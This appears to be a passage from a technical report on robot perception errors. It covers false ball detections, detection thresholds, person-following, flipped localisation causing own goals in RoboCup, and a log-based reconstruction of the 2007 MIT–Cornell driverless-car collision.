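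Before training a small network to find balls, the researchers trained it on other tasks that needed no hand-made labels, such as colouring a grey image and tracing edges. Another task taught the network to separate balls from everything else. It used three image patches at a time: a ball (a), another ball (p) and something that is not a ball (n). The network converts each patch into a list of numbers, and training reduces the loss

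L = max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α, 0),

where d is the distance between two such lists and α is a chosen margin. The loss reaches zero only when the non-ball is further from the first ball than the second ball is, by at least α. The researchers concentrated on the hardest cases, in which the non-ball lay closest to a ball. A white shoe would be a useful example of this kind, provided that the training images contained one.

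Another method, meta-learning, searches for starting values from which a network can adapt to a new venue using only a few labelled images. It reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for a network trained from scratch. The F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are real balls) with recall (the share of real balls that the network detects), rose from 0.890 to 0.904.

These gains are modest and don't measure how many false balls a robot would see in a match. At 96.1% accuracy, 3.9% of answers were wrong, but Lin and colleagues did not report how many of those were false balls and how many were misses. The test images may also be harder or easier than what a robot usually sees. Affinita, one of the researchers, told Robohub in *Self-supervised learning for soccer ball detection and beyond* (2025) that SPQR had used the detector at RoboCup 2025, and that it needed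 much less data for its final training and coped better with changes in lighting than the previous year's model. SPQR came fourth. These results are encouraging, but the two models played in different venues against different opponents.

Very low error rates are also hard to measure. If a detector makes no false detections on n independent images without a ball, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 such images with no false detections.

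### Why a small error rate still produces many false balls

The earlier estimate of a phantom ball every three minutes assumed one decision per image, but some software classifies many candidates in each image. Suppose a robot's software checks 200 candidates per image at 30 images a second, and its classifier wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 candidates that are not balls. With these invented numbers, the classifier makes 6,000 decisions a second and detects 0.6 phantom balls a second, or 360 in ten minutes.

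The share of detections that are real also depends on how often the ball is in view. A robot's camera takes 18,000 images in ten minutes. If the ball is in view in half of them and the classifier finds it 90% of the time, there are 8,100 true detections and 360 false ones, so about 96% of detections are real. If other robots block the view and the ball appears in only 5% of images, there are 810 true detections and still 360 false ones, so only 69% are real. The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, and statisticians call the difference a base-rate effect.

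If the errors are random, requiring repeated detections in the same place removes nearly all of them. After one false ball, the chance of another at the same spot in the next image is 1 in 10,000, assuming the classifier checks one candidate there. Requiring two detections in a row would cut the 360 false balls to 0.036, or about one in every four and a half hours of play. The real ball would still be detected in both images 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and the delay would be a thirtieth of a second.

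A shoe that stays in view can pass the same test because the next image shows it from almost the same angle, so the classifier will probably repeat its mistake. If the classifier accepts the shoe in 90% of images, the shoe passes in 81% of pairs. Requiring ten detections in a row cuts the pass rate to 35% for both the shoe and the ball, so it does not help. A shoe on a referee who is standing still may even pass more often than a ball that robots keep kicking.

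The software needs different evidence to reject the shoe. B-Human's 2016 robots discarded any ball that appeared where a teammate had reported standing, since it was probably part of the teammate. The HULKs combined ball positions from all their robots and favoured the largest group of positions that agreed. Essig and colleagues found this quite robust when a single robot saw a false ball. When groups were the same size, the software chose the one containing the ball that a robot had seen for longest, so it could choose a shoe that one robot had been watching for some time over the real ball that another had just found. Agreement is also weaker evidence when all the robots use the same detector.

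### Where to set the threshold

At some point the software has to decide whether a detection is good enough to act on. Let p be the probability that the object is the ball. Walking to something that is not the ball has a cost C_FP, for a false positive, and ignoring the real ball has a cost C_FN, for a false negative. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP and the expected cost of ignoring the detection is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

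(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN.

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the robot should act when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a team considers a missed ball four times as bad as a wasted walk, the threshold is 0.2, so the robot should go after some objects that are probably not the ball. If the team considers a wasted walk four times as bad as a missed ball, the threshold is 0.8. In the example above, a robot with that threshold should act on a single detection when 96% of detections are real, but not when only 69% are.

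The formula requires a true probability. A network's confidence score can't be treated as one unless someone has checked that, for example, about 80% of detections scored 0.8 are balls, and that result may not hold at a different venue. The formula also assumes that the robot must choose now, but it could often wait for another image. B-Human's 2019 software used two thresholds. It labelled a ball "seen" if the score was above the higher threshold and "guessed" if it was only above the lower one. Röfer and colleagues noted that lowering both thresholds would produce more detections but reduce precision.

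Nothing in the camera image determines the two costs. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many wasted walks a found ball is worth, which is a value judgement even if it appears in the code only as a number in the vision settings. The judgement can also enter through training. The HULKs trained their first network with a score called F2 and their second with F1. Both belong to the family

F_β = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP),

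where TP, FN and FP are the numbers of balls found, balls missed and false balls. In F2, β is 2, so a miss counts four times as much as a false ball. In F1 they count equally. The heavier penalty for misses makes sense in the first network, because a false ball there usually costs only the time the second network needs to reject it.

In football and in the Subterranean Challenge, the team that chose the threshold bears most of these consequences, but when a driverless car brakes for phantom obstacles, other people bear some of them.

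Thresholds also make a single incident harder to diagnose. With a threshold of 0.2, a robot will sometimes chase a shoe because its team accepted that risk, so one such chase does not show that anything is broken. It would still count as a competence failure under true-state replay. But if the team's view of how serious each error is implies a threshold of 0.8 and someone has set it to 0.2, the setting does not match what the team wants, and better training images would fix only part of the problem. An investigator should record the threshold and ask the team how serious it considers each error.

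### Robots that follow the wrong person

Robots in RoboCup@Home, a league for household service robots, can also follow the wrong person. In a test called Carry My Luggage, a robot has five minutes to pick up a bag and follow its operator to a car, getting past obstacles that include a crowd. If the robot loses the operator, it may follow someone else.

RoboCup@Home's *Forms & Score Sheets* (2024) awards 300 points for following the person to the car, out of 1,015 available in one attempt. A robot that needs help to find its operator again loses 50 points for natural interaction, 100 for unnatural interaction and 200 for direct contact. There is no separate penalty for following the wrong person, although the drink-serving test deducts 50 points for each wrong guest a robot approaches. A robot that leaves with a stranger can therefore receive the same score as one that stops, so readers cannot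 tell from the scores how often robots follow the wrong person.

The points imply a threshold for following someone without asking. Suppose a robot that has lost its operator sees someone who may be the right person. If it follows a stranger and never reaches the car, it loses 300 points. If it asks the right person to wave, and the referees count this as natural interaction, it loses 50. The robot should then follow without asking only if it is at least 300/350, or 86%, sure. A later edition of RoboCup@Home's *Forms & Score Sheets* gives 200 points for following a host and again deducts 50 for finding the operator by natural interaction, which lowers the threshold to 80%. If the robot could notice its mistake and recover, it would lose fewer points by following a stranger, and the threshold would be lower still. Outside a competition, the owner of the luggage might prefer a much higher threshold.

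The UT Austin Villa@Home team's method for following a person shows how a robot can switch to the wrong one. According to the team's report, *Solving Service Robot Tasks* (2019), its robot photographed the operator and then tracked the operator's legs with a laser scanner, which had a wider view than its camera. When the legs disappeared, the robot compared the colours of people's clothes with the photograph and followed the best match if the similarity exceeded a threshold. Otherwise, it asked the operator to wave and looked for the closest person waving.

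Someone in similar clothes could pass the colour test, and a waving bystander could be closer than the operator. The team reported that the robot followed and found people fairly well in uncrowded spaces but would need more accurate identification elsewhere. A higher similarity threshold would have led to fewer mistakes over clothes but more requests to wave, and it would not have helped the robot tell one waving person from another.

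The problem extends beyond this team. *Autonomous Person-Specific Following Robot* (2020) reports that most existing trackers follow people anonymously, so robots that use them often can't identify the person they are following. Its method adds face recognition to an anonymous tracker. But after losing the operator, the robot has to see their face to identify them again, and a robot following behind someone mostly sees their back.

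It is unclear how often robots in the competition follow the wrong person. *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home* (2019) reports that robots had become less likely to lose their target since 2006 and could cope with people crossing or standing between them and the target. In 2014 they could follow someone into and out of a lift, or go round a dense crowd to rejoin that person. But the tests had not included lifts or crowds since 2015, so according to the review it was unclear whether robots still had these abilities. The 2024 test included a crowd, which suggests that the organisers wanted such evidence again.

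A laboratory trial gives a better count, though under easier conditions. In *CARPE-ID* (2023), a robot followed five people over ten runs totalling 837 metres while others worked nearby. The people being followed changed their appearance and passed behind obstacles, but the robot stayed with the right person every time. Ten successes don't rule out a fairly high failure rate. If the runs were independent, a robot that failed in one run out of four would complete all ten about 6% of the time.

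## Robots that were wrong about where they were

A robot that has found the real ball must still work out its own position on the field to kick in the right direction. Several RoboCup teams have reported robots that lost track of their position and played towards their own goal. The two halves of the field look identical, so a robot that confuses them cannot discover its mistake by looking at the goals and lines.

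### How a robot estimates its position

A robot's pose is its position and the direction it faces. Many football robots estimate their pose with a particle filter, which keeps a set of guesses, called particles, and gradually replaces the poor ones. *UPennalizers Robocup 2014 Standard Platform League Team Description Paper* (Akatsuka, He and colleagues, 2014) describes a version that uses 200 particles and works in four steps.

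1. Start. The software places the particles wherever the robot could be. Before a match, the University of Pennsylvania team placed them along the sides of its own half, where its robots entered the field.

2. Move. As the robot walks, the software uses the joint angles to calculate how far each step has carried and turned it, and moves every particle by the same amount. This calculation is called odometry. Its errors add up, particularly when another robot pushes this one.

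3. Compare. When the camera detects a landmark such as a goalpost, the software works out where that landmark should appear from each particle's pose. It gives more weight to particles whose prediction is close to what the camera saw, and adjusts their poses slightly.

4. Redraw. Ten times a second, the software draws a new set of particles from the old one, favouring those with more weight. Over time, the particles gather around poses that fit what the robot has seen.

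B-Human's *Self-Localization* describes a filter that works with far fewer guesses, using only 12 particles, each with its own Kalman filter to refine its pose. The team reports that the filter's estimates are usually within a few centimetres of the robot's true position. B-Human listed the same method in its answers to the league's 2026 software survey.

### Two poses with the same view

Football robots could once tell the ends of the field apart by colour. In the Standard Platform League, one goal was yellow and the other blue until 2012, when both became yellow. Lee and colleagues reported that the KidSize class followed in 2013, with goalposts of one colour and no landmarks unique to either half. A compass would let robots tell the ends apart, but *CLAP* (Fernandez, Hou and colleagues, 2025) explains that humanoid robots may use only sensors with a biological equivalent, which allows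 cameras but not magnetometers. *Grown-up NimbRo Robots Winning RoboCup 2017 Humanoid AdultSize Soccer Competitions* (2018) dates the magnetometer ban to 2017 and says that the ban and the identical halves made localisation much more difficult.

Let the centre of the field be (0, 0), with x measured towards the opponents' goal and y across the field. A robot at (x, y) facing direction θ has the same view of the goals and markings as one at (−x, −y) facing θ + 180°. The second pose is the first rotated 180° around the centre spot, although people usually call it a mirror image.

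Better vision does not help a robot tell its true pose from the flipped one. Fernandez and colleagues' method, used on the champion robot ARTEMIS, takes every pair of landmarks the robot sees and calculates each pose from which that pair would look as it does. In an example with every landmark in view and no errors, this produced 2,278 candidate poses. Of these, 595 fell on the true pose and another 595 on the flipped one.

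Bayes' rule shows why more looking does not break the tie. It multiplies the odds between two poses by the ratio of how likely each pose makes the new observation:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | pose A) / P(observation | pose B).

Suppose a robot's estimate gives poses A and B equal odds, and it sees a penalty mark two metres ahead. If this view is 30% likely from pose A, it is also 30% likely from pose B, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 50:50 however many times the robot looks. Odds of 99:1 would also stay at 99:1. Seeing ambiguous landmarks therefore doesn't weaken a correct estimate of which way the robot is playing, but it also gives a flipped robot no evidence of its error.

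A particle filter can converge on one pose without evidence. If half the particles are at each of two poses, redrawing will sometimes select more particles from one group by chance, and these differences can add up until the other group disappears. The share of particles at a pose is therefore a poor guide to the probability that the robot is there. Bader, Prankl and Vincze (2013), in *Visual Room-Awareness for Humanoid Robot Self-Localization*, wrote that a system would find the correct pose "only by accident" if it used only the symmetric field.

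Teams break the tie between the two candidate poses by starting from a known pose and keeping track of it. The rules place each robot at the edge of its own half, facing the field, before the match. The method in *Fast and Robust Localization for Humanoid Soccer Robot via Iterative Landmark Matching* (2025) tries six possible starting poses and keeps the one that best matches the landmarks. After that, the software can choose whichever candidate is closer to its previous estimate, as ARTEMIS does, but this fails if that estimate is closer to the wrong one.

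### Why midfield is the dangerous place

Lee and colleagues, whose University of Pennsylvania team won the 2013 KidSize tournament, found that a robot's estimate of its orientation could flip when other robots pushed it around near the centre of the field. The error in its estimated pose grew until the particles settled on the flipped orientation.

The two candidate positions are twice as far apart as the robot is from the centre spot. On the 14 by 9 metre field that ARTEMIS plays on, they are 16.6 metres apart for a robot in a corner, but only one metre apart for a robot half a metre from the centre spot. Near the centre, the robot's remembered position therefore does little to show which candidate is correct, and the robot has to rely on its remembered direction. NTURoboPAL (2012), a Standard Platform League team, gave the example of a collision that turns a robot 180 degrees without the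 robot detecting it, which would make the remembered direction wrong.

Falls have a similar effect, because a robot is unsure which way it faces when it gets up. Barrett, Genter and colleagues (2012) reported in *UT Austin Villa 2012* that a robot near the edge of the field could work this out by looking around, since it still knew roughly where it was, but a robot in the middle had two symmetrical answers. A University of Hamburg team reported that its robot fell in the middle of the field, chose the wrong side and scored an own goal. The team scored in the correct goal in the second half, and the match finished 1–1.

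### Using a teammate's view of the ball

The field markings come in matching pairs, but there is only one ball, so a robot can check which half it is in by comparing where it places the ball with where a reliable teammate places it. Lee and colleagues chose the goalkeeper as that teammate because, under their strategy, it never went near the centre of the field and so was the robot least likely to have flipped. If the goalkeeper sees the ball in its own half while a field player places the same ball in the opponents' half, the field player has probably flipped. Akatsuka and colleagues' version of the correction then turned all the field player's particles around the centre of the field.

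To continue the invented example, suppose the goalkeeper's report is nine times as likely if the field player is at pose A as if it is at pose B. The odds of pose A rise from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. A second report of the same strength from an independent source would raise them to 81:1, or almost 99%.

A report is this informative only when the ball is well away from the centre. Near the centre line, a small error by the goalkeeper puts the ball in the wrong half, and the ratio falls towards 1. Lee and colleagues therefore ruled out the correction there, but the robot could still score from that distance, so they needed a second remedy for midfield.

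UT Austin Villa, the 2012 Standard Platform League champions, did not want one robot going the wrong way to mislead the rest. Each robot kept a counter that went up by one when a teammate reported the ball near the point opposite the robot's own estimate of its position, and down by one when the two agreed. At a set threshold, the software created a new estimate at the flipped pose and gave it a high probability. This is a simple form of the Bayesian calculation, since adding one to the counter is like multiplying the odds by a fixed amount. But as Barrett and colleagues described it, the counter tallied messages rather than teammates, so repeated messages from one mistaken robot could still have pushed a teammate's counter to the threshold if no other robot was reporting a ball.

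B-Human (2012) tracked the confidence of each robot's direction estimate and compared the robot's ball sightings only with those of teammates whose position estimates had high confidence. This filters out some incorrect sightings, but a robot that has mistaken one end of the field for the other can also have a high-confidence estimate.

B-Human deleted its flip-correction code for RoboCup 2023 and gave three reasons. False ball detections, by a robot or by several of its teammates at once, had previously caused the code to flip correct position estimates. The team had seen no robots that needed the correction at RoboCup 2019. The league had also cut the number of messages robots could send, so they received less information about where their teammates saw the ball.

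The first reason is the most serious. Suppose a robot has 99% confidence in its pose, which is correct, and a teammate mistakes a shoe on the other side of the field for the ball. Suppose also that the software treats this report as nine times as likely when the pose is flipped. The robot's confidence then falls to 92%. A second such report lowers it to 55% and a third to 12%, because the software counts the same shoe as new evidence each time. B-Human considered making the correction stricter, but noted that it might then fail to act when a robot's pose really was flipped.

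The other two reasons depend more on the team and the year. B-Human's 2019 robots went a tournament without a flip, which is good evidence about those robots but weak evidence about a team whose robots fall more often. The message limit has also eased. B-Human won in 2023 while sending less than four bytes per second per robot on average, but it now sends messages at regular intervals because the new Humanoid Soccer League allows more of them. A correction makes sense if it reverses more flips than it causes, so a team needs to know how often its robots flip and how often they report false balls.

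### Evidence from the room and the referee

Correction by teammates also fails when a team has only one robot left. Bader and colleagues pointed out that if that robot falls, no other robot is tracking the ball. Their software instead used the surroundings beyond the field. It divided them into tiles, recorded the mix of colours in each, and compared the camera image with that record. If the colours matched the opposite direction better, the software flipped the robot's estimated pose.

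In one test, a Nao, the small humanoid used in the Standard Platform League, was deliberately started with its pose flipped. When the robot stood still and moved only its head, the software corrected the pose in 18 of 20 trials, after 23 seconds on average. When the robot walked, the software succeeded in all ten trials but took 34 seconds. In the two failures, the robot had learned the background while its pose was wrong, and came to treat the wrong background as correct. These results are encouraging, but the test was small and the correction was slow for a robot that could be playing in the wrong direction.

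B-Human's 2012 robots often fell or collided and had unreliable wireless, so many ended up in a state the team called "alone and confused". To work out which goal was its own, such a robot kicked the ball over the sideline near the middle of the field and watched where the referee put it back. Under the rules at the time, the referee placed the ball one metre closer to the goal of the team that had last touched it. This method needed no teammate, but if the referee put the ball on the wrong side, the robot went on playing towards the wrong goal.

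### Holding back the shot

Lee and colleagues' second remedy restricted the robot's kicks instead of correcting its pose. If a robot fell near the centre, the software immediately labelled it as confused and did not let it kick directly at goal until it was sure of its pose. In the meantime, the robot moved the ball towards the side of the field, which kept the ball in play without risking an own goal.

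It also made the goalkeeper's next report more useful. If the ball is on the centre line three metres to the left of the centre spot, a flipped robot believes the ball is three metres to the right, and the goalkeeper only has to see which side the ball is on to show which pose is correct. When the ball is on the centre spot, both poses put it in the same place, so the goalkeeper's report can't distinguish them.

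A simple calculation shows when holding back is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the robot has the right pose. A shot is worth g if it goes towards the opponents' goal, and −g if it goes towards the robot's own. Its expected value is

p × g + (1 − p) × (−g) = (2p − 1)g.

At 50%, the shot is worth nothing on average, however good the kick. At 90% it is worth 0.8g, and below 50% its average value is negative.

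Moving the ball sideways has much the same immediate effect whichever pose is right. Its value comes from the shot the robot may get later. Suppose a teammate will by then tell the robot for certain which pose is right, but opponents may take the ball first, so the later shot is worth only 0.6g on average. Shooting now is worth (2p − 1)g, which is more than 0.6g only if p is above 80%. A robot that is 70% sure would average 0.4g by shooting and 0.6g by waiting. If the teammate's report is right only 90% of the time, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.6g = 0.48g, and the threshold drops to 74%. In the last seconds of a match there may be no later shot, and then shooting is better whenever p is above 50%.

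The formula probably understates the danger, because opponents have little reason to block a shot at the robot's own goal. If that makes a shot in the wrong direction worth −1.5g, the robot must be 60% sure of its direction for the expected value of shooting to reach zero, and more than 84% sure for shooting to be better than waiting for a later shot worth 0.6g.

Few robots could apply these thresholds directly, since a particle filter's confidence can approach certainty by accident. Lee and colleagues' rule avoided this problem by responding to falls near the centre, which make a flip likely regardless of the filter's confidence. It would miss a flip caused by a push that left the robot standing. B-Human's 2012 software covered some of those cases by lowering a robot's confidence after collisions, which it detected from unexpected arm movements.

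UT Austin Villa had earlier used a more drastic version. At the 2012 US Open, its robots stayed down if they fell near the middle of the field. They took a 30-second penalty for failing to get up, then returned to play from a known position. This removed the risk of choosing the wrong direction but left the team a player short during the penalty. The team considered this good enough for a tournament where every team was still developing its software, but not for RoboCup, where it used the counter instead.

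### A fault that keeps coming back

The NUbots' debriefs show flips or similar errors in every year from 2021 to 2025 except 2022, when the team had no working localisation.

In 2021 the cause was the old code that treated every goalpost as one of the opponents'. This is worse than a symmetric field, because seeing a goalpost becomes evidence for the wrong pose instead of being neutral. Suppose a robot is 95% sure of its correct pose (odds of 19:1) and turns to look at its own goal. Software that accepts only the opponents' goalposts might calculate that this view is 20 times more likely under the flipped pose. The odds would fall to 19:20 after one look and 19:400 after two, so a correctly placed robot could lose its direction by looking at its own goal.

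When the robot looks at the opponents' goal, the same assumption gives the right answer and even makes the robot more certain of it. This may help explain how the code lasted so long. The NUbots passed their penalty shoot-out tests that year, but a robot taking a penalty faces the opponents' goal, so those tests could not have exposed the assumption. The team did not trust its localisation system, mainly because of problems with detecting goals and moving the head, so it left localisation out of its final match.

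The 2023 entry describes a bug that made the software place the robot on the wrong side of the field in the second half of matches. Sims and colleagues did not record the cause. Because the bug appeared after half-time, it may have come from setting the wrong starting pose. If so, neither collisions nor falls caused it, and a better particle filter would not have helped.

The 2024 team listed "Flipping localisation" in its debrief, and the 2025 team wrote that the pose "flipped a few times". The 2024 team also called its localisation a big improvement, and the 2025 team was pleased with how well it could reset the estimate during play, but neither debrief counts the flips, so it is unclear whether they became rarer. After the 2024 tournament, the team planned to use communication between robots to improve localisation. That could correct some flips, but in 2025 the robots detected many phantom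 balls, the kind of error that led B-Human to distrust its own correction.

### Why a better player does more damage

An own goal after a flip is a competence failure, because the robot's objective is correct. The robot may still do everything else well, finding the real ball, walking to it, lining up and shooting.

A robot with the wrong pose does more harm when its other skills are better. A flipped robot that can barely kick will probably lose the ball or fall over before it reaches its own goal. In 2013, Lee and colleagues' team introduced a new kick that sent the ball 292 centimetres on average, compared with 188 for the old one, and took no longer to start. Their robots could now score from the centre of the field with one kick instead of two. The team said the kick helped it greatly that year. But a flipped robot could now score an own goal from there with one kick, without the interval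 before a second kick in which the goalkeeper might have corrected the robot's pose.

Robots have improved a great deal since then. The German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI, 2026) reported that the robots in RoboCup's Middle Division were much larger and faster than the Nao, and that B-Human averaged 9.2 goals a game with them. At that level of play, even a brief flip near midfield could cost a goal.

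Teams can also improve a kick more easily than they can test protection against own goals, because measuring how far a kick goes takes only one robot and a ball. Lee and colleagues noted that testing flip correction properly takes a goalkeeper and a field player together. UT Austin Villa built a simulator for this purpose, in which a whole team of robots received invented observations, and used it to set the counter's thresholds before the tournament.

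## Reconstructing one incident: the MIT–Cornell collision of 2007

Robot football teams seldom have the logs that a full diagnosis needs. The driverless cars in DARPA's Urban Challenge carried much larger computers, and when two of them collided, both had recorded what their software detected and decided. About four and a half hours into the race, MIT's Land Rover, Talos, overtook Cornell's Chevrolet Tahoe, Skynet, at a junction and turned in front of it just as Skynet moved off. Both cars were moving at about walking pace and finished the race with minor scrapes.

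Explanations from the first few days were incomplete. In *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, Oren (2007) reported that a team member blamed a throttle-controller bug for Skynet stalling before the collision. MIT Technology Review's *MIT Comes in Fourth at Urban Challenge, Plays by Different Rules* (2007) reported that officials had not determined which team was at fault. Fletcher and colleagues studied the logs and found that Skynet had stopped because its planning software could not find a path it classified as drivable.

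### One timeline from two logs

Both logs record the impact, as a sudden change in Skynet's heading and a 0.3-metre shove to Talos, so an investigator can use it as time zero for both cars. The investigator can then time the last second closely, but the published account gives mainly the order of earlier events.

| Time | Skynet (Cornell) | Talos (MIT) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Drives about two car lengths into the junction and stops | Stops behind the DARPA chase vehicle following Skynet |
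| First delay | Reverses to the stop line | Starts to pass the chase vehicle, then stops because Skynet has backed onto its goal point |
| Second attempt | Moves forward and stops again | Drives to the stop line, gives way, then pulls out to Skynet's left |
| Overtaking | Moves off at about 1.5 m/s | Turns right, in front of Skynet |
| −1.0 s | Starts tracking Talos as a moving object | |
| −0.55 s | | Planner has no safe path left |
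| −0.5 s | Loses track of Talos and assumes it is continuing as before | |
| −0.4 s | | Is coasting when DARPA pauses it |
| 0 | Impact | Impact at 1.5 m/s |
| +0.75 s | | Comes to rest |

Skynet reversed about three car lengths according to the account from outside the cars, but one car length according to the account based on Skynet's own software. Talos's log isn't enough to determine the distance, but it shows that Skynet backed up far enough to cover the point Talos was heading for.

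### Skynet: a phantom obstacle in a narrow lane

Skynet's software built its lanes by joining DARPA's GPS waypoints with straight lines. On a sharp bend, these lines cut off part of the real road, and at this junction concrete barriers took up much of the rest. The planner could not choose a path outside the lane, so a small error in the measured position of a barrier could leave it with no path at all, and the car braked. Most of these errors cleared within one or two planning cycles, each lasting a tenth of a second. The narrow lane also forced Skynet close to the barriers, and its lasers and radars produced more false detections within 1.5 metres of an obstacle.

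The software also had to decide which object each sensor measurement belonged to. Shortly before the collision, it assigned some measurements wrongly and created a phantom obstacle partway into the lane. It deleted the phantom after about two seconds, but the effect lasted long enough for the planner to declare the lane blocked and start a recovery mode.

The recovery mode reversed the car so that it could try the turn again, ignoring small obstacles. When laser errors made the turn look impossible once more, the software ignored the lane boundaries as well, but the barriers still seemed to block the way. Cornell had forbidden a second reverse, to stop the car going back and forth forever, so Skynet waited on a timer. Then a slight change in the sensor data made the path look clear, and Skynet set off while Talos was passing.

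Two parts of the planner ignored Talos. One reacted to traffic but left out vehicles outside Skynet's lane, including Talos. The other planned the path and used only objects that restricted it, and Talos was not yet in front. Skynet's side-facing lasers could not measure speed, so the software did not track Talos as a moving object until the front lasers detected it, a second before impact. By then Skynet had barriers on one side and Talos on the other.

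The recovery mode had therefore allowed Skynet to leave its lane while another rule still made it ignore cars outside that lane. Fletcher and colleagues describe the two rules separately, and the mismatch between them is this report's inference. It suggests that when a recovery mode widens the area a robot may enter, the robot should also watch for traffic across that wider area.

### Talos: a car classified as a fixed object

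MIT's software classified objects as moving or static rather than trying to recognise vehicles. An object had to exceed 3.0 m/s, or about 11 km/h, to count as moving. Skynet was travelling at about 1.5 m/s, so Talos's planner treated it as static.

A bug in its map put Talos in a position to overtake. The road narrowed from two lanes to one before the junction, but the software kept clearing a strip where the second lane had been. This made the remaining lane 3 metres too wide on the left, so Talos found room to squeeze past the chase vehicle without entering its passing mode. MIT's own account of its car, *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle* by Leonard, How and colleagues, instead says that the software mistook the chase vehicle for a fixed roadside feature, such as a tree. The two explanations are compatible, because the extra width would make a chase vehicle in the middle of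 the real lane appear to be at the edge.

At the stop line, Talos checked for traffic from the left and found none. Its goal point moved to the far side of the junction and then further down the road, past Skynet. The software kept a gap behind obstacles in a lane except inside junctions, where the designers had assumed obstacles would be things like signposts and traffic islands.

Talos then had to turn right to enter the exit lane at a shallow enough angle. Skynet moved forward and closed the gap between itself and the left-hand lane boundary, and Talos's planner could no longer find a path that ended in a safe stop. In an emergency, Talos braked as hard as possible while keeping the steering from the last workable path. That path turned right, so Talos braked while steering into Skynet.

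### Why MIT set the threshold so high

MIT's first detector classified any object about the size of a car as a car, which produced many false positives in cluttered streets. The software also depended too heavily on those classifications. During a DARPA visit in June 2007, the software briefly lost track of a waiting vehicle, found it again and gave it a new identification number. The vehicle looked like a new arrival at the junction, so Talos went first when it should have waited. The team switched to distinguishing moving objects from static ones, which was easier and worked better in clutter.

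But fixed objects often seemed to move. When Talos drove past a gap between two obstacles, its lasers measured a small patch of whatever lay behind, and the patch changed as the car moved. Suppose the car drives parallel to a wall at speed v, the gap is d metres away and the wall is D metres away. The visible patch then slides in the opposite direction at

v × (D − d) / d.

If the car is moving at 2 m/s, with the gap 5 metres away and the wall 10 metres away, the patch slides at 2 m/s, and a threshold of 3.0 m/s correctly rejects it. If the wall is 15 metres away, the patch slides at 4 m/s and is mistaken for a vehicle. These distances are invented, but Fletcher and colleagues show a real case in which walls beside the entrance to one zone produced phantom moving obstacles. In a manuscript version of their analysis, they describe the high threshold as necessary to make such errors less frequent.

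This is the same trade-off as in choosing a confidence threshold for a football robot's ball detector, but here a missed vehicle could cause a collision. Missing a vehicle mattered most when its speed was just below the threshold. Leonard and colleagues explained that when the software did not know a moving object's intended path, it predicted the object's movement three seconds ahead, assuming constant speed. A car at 3.1 m/s would therefore have had more than nine metres of road reserved in front of it, while a car at 2.9 m/s would have had none.

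### Talos's other incidents

Talos had hit another car about an hour and a half earlier because of the same misclassification. It met Caroline, the German team CarOLO's car, in an open area without lanes. Caroline was standing still and then drove slowly towards Talos, whose software treated it as a static obstacle that kept appearing in new places. Talos repeatedly planned to steer left around it. Talos braked just before impact but could not stop.

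Leonard and colleagues did not know why Caroline had not used the free space on the other side. Rauskolb, in *Caroline*, gives a likely reason: the car applied DARPA's rules for an obstacle field and tried to pass by pulling right. Because the cars were facing each other, Caroline's right was Talos's left, and both were heading for the same gap. Detailed logs from Caroline were missing, so a joint reconstruction like the one with Cornell is not possible.

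The two teams' accounts also differ on blame. Leonard told MIT Technology Review that both teams agreed CarOLO was at fault in a near head-on crash, but Rauskolb called its cause unresolved. Leonard may have meant an earlier near miss in which Caroline turned left across Talos's path. Rauskolb acknowledged that Caroline failed to give way in that incident, although the logs did not show why.

Talos did better when its software classified the other car as moving. In that near miss, it predicted Caroline's path and began an emergency stop before DARPA paused both cars. Later it braked and swerved to avoid Odin, Virginia Tech's car, which had pulled away quickly at a junction. After the Skynet collision, Talos turned across the front of the University of Pennsylvania's Little Ben, which its software had classified as a creeping static obstacle, but the cars did not touch. Both collisions and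 one close call therefore followed a static classification, and the other two close calls followed a moving one. Five incidents are too few to calculate a meaningful rate, but they fit the explanation from the logs.

Talos also stopped for obstacles that weren't there. When it moved jerkily on a dirt road during the race, Leonard suspected that the software was mistaking dirt mounds along the edges for stationary objects. He was right that it was detecting false obstacles, but probably wrong about the cause. Leonard and colleagues later reported from the logs that the kerb detector had mistaken the crest of a steep gravel road for a road edge. The team had written code to discard any edge that ran straight across the road, but this road also sloped down at the sides, so the false edges appeared as diagonal lines and the code didn't discard them.

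### Recovery modes that relax safety constraints

A car that waited for every false obstacle to disappear might never finish, so both teams programmed their cars to relax constraints after a period without progress. Talos gradually removed an extra 30-centimetre safety margin around obstacles. After 30 seconds, its planner could plan paths over kerbs, but with a heavy penalty, and after 80 seconds it entered a failsafe mode with looser lane limits. On the gravel road, Talos repeatedly sat still for 30 seconds until its planner stopped treating the phantom kerbs as barriers.

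In the qualifying rounds, Talos's failsafe logic proved both useful and dangerous. At the start of one trial, the software mistook a ramp over a six-inch drop for a ditch, and the car could leave only after the failsafe logic relaxed the constraint. In another trial, a line of traffic barrels really did close the road, but the failsafe mode loosened the lane limits and Talos drove round the barrels instead of turning back. The team changed the logic, but in the next trial at that course the recovery mode opened a route across kerbs and behind DARPA's observation tent, and officials intervened.

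A timer cannot distinguish a real obstacle from a false one, because the car makes no progress in either case. Which constraints the timer can remove matters more. Even with the extra margin at zero, Talos's planner was supposed to avoid every obstacle it had detected. Skynet's recovery mode could eventually ignore detected obstacles, starting with the smallest, which would have been more dangerous than Talos's approach if one of them had been real.

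Skynet's recovery mode ran ten times in the six-hour race, including once just before the collision. If the runs were independent and equally risky, one collision in ten runs would be compatible with a true risk per run of anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. The planner disregarded Talos because of its ordinary traffic rules, not because of the relaxed constraints. Recovery mode contributed most clearly by reversing Skynet and keeping it in the junction while Talos caught up.

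### Removing one cause at a time

An investigator can find out which causes mattered by removing each one from the timeline in turn and asking whether the collision would still have happened. Some of the answers below come directly from Fletcher and colleagues, and others are inferences from their account.

| Cause removed | Probable result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The extra 3 metres of lane on Talos's map | Talos queues behind the chase vehicle | Fletcher and colleagues |
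| Skynet's final move forward | Talos completes the pass | Fletcher and colleagues |
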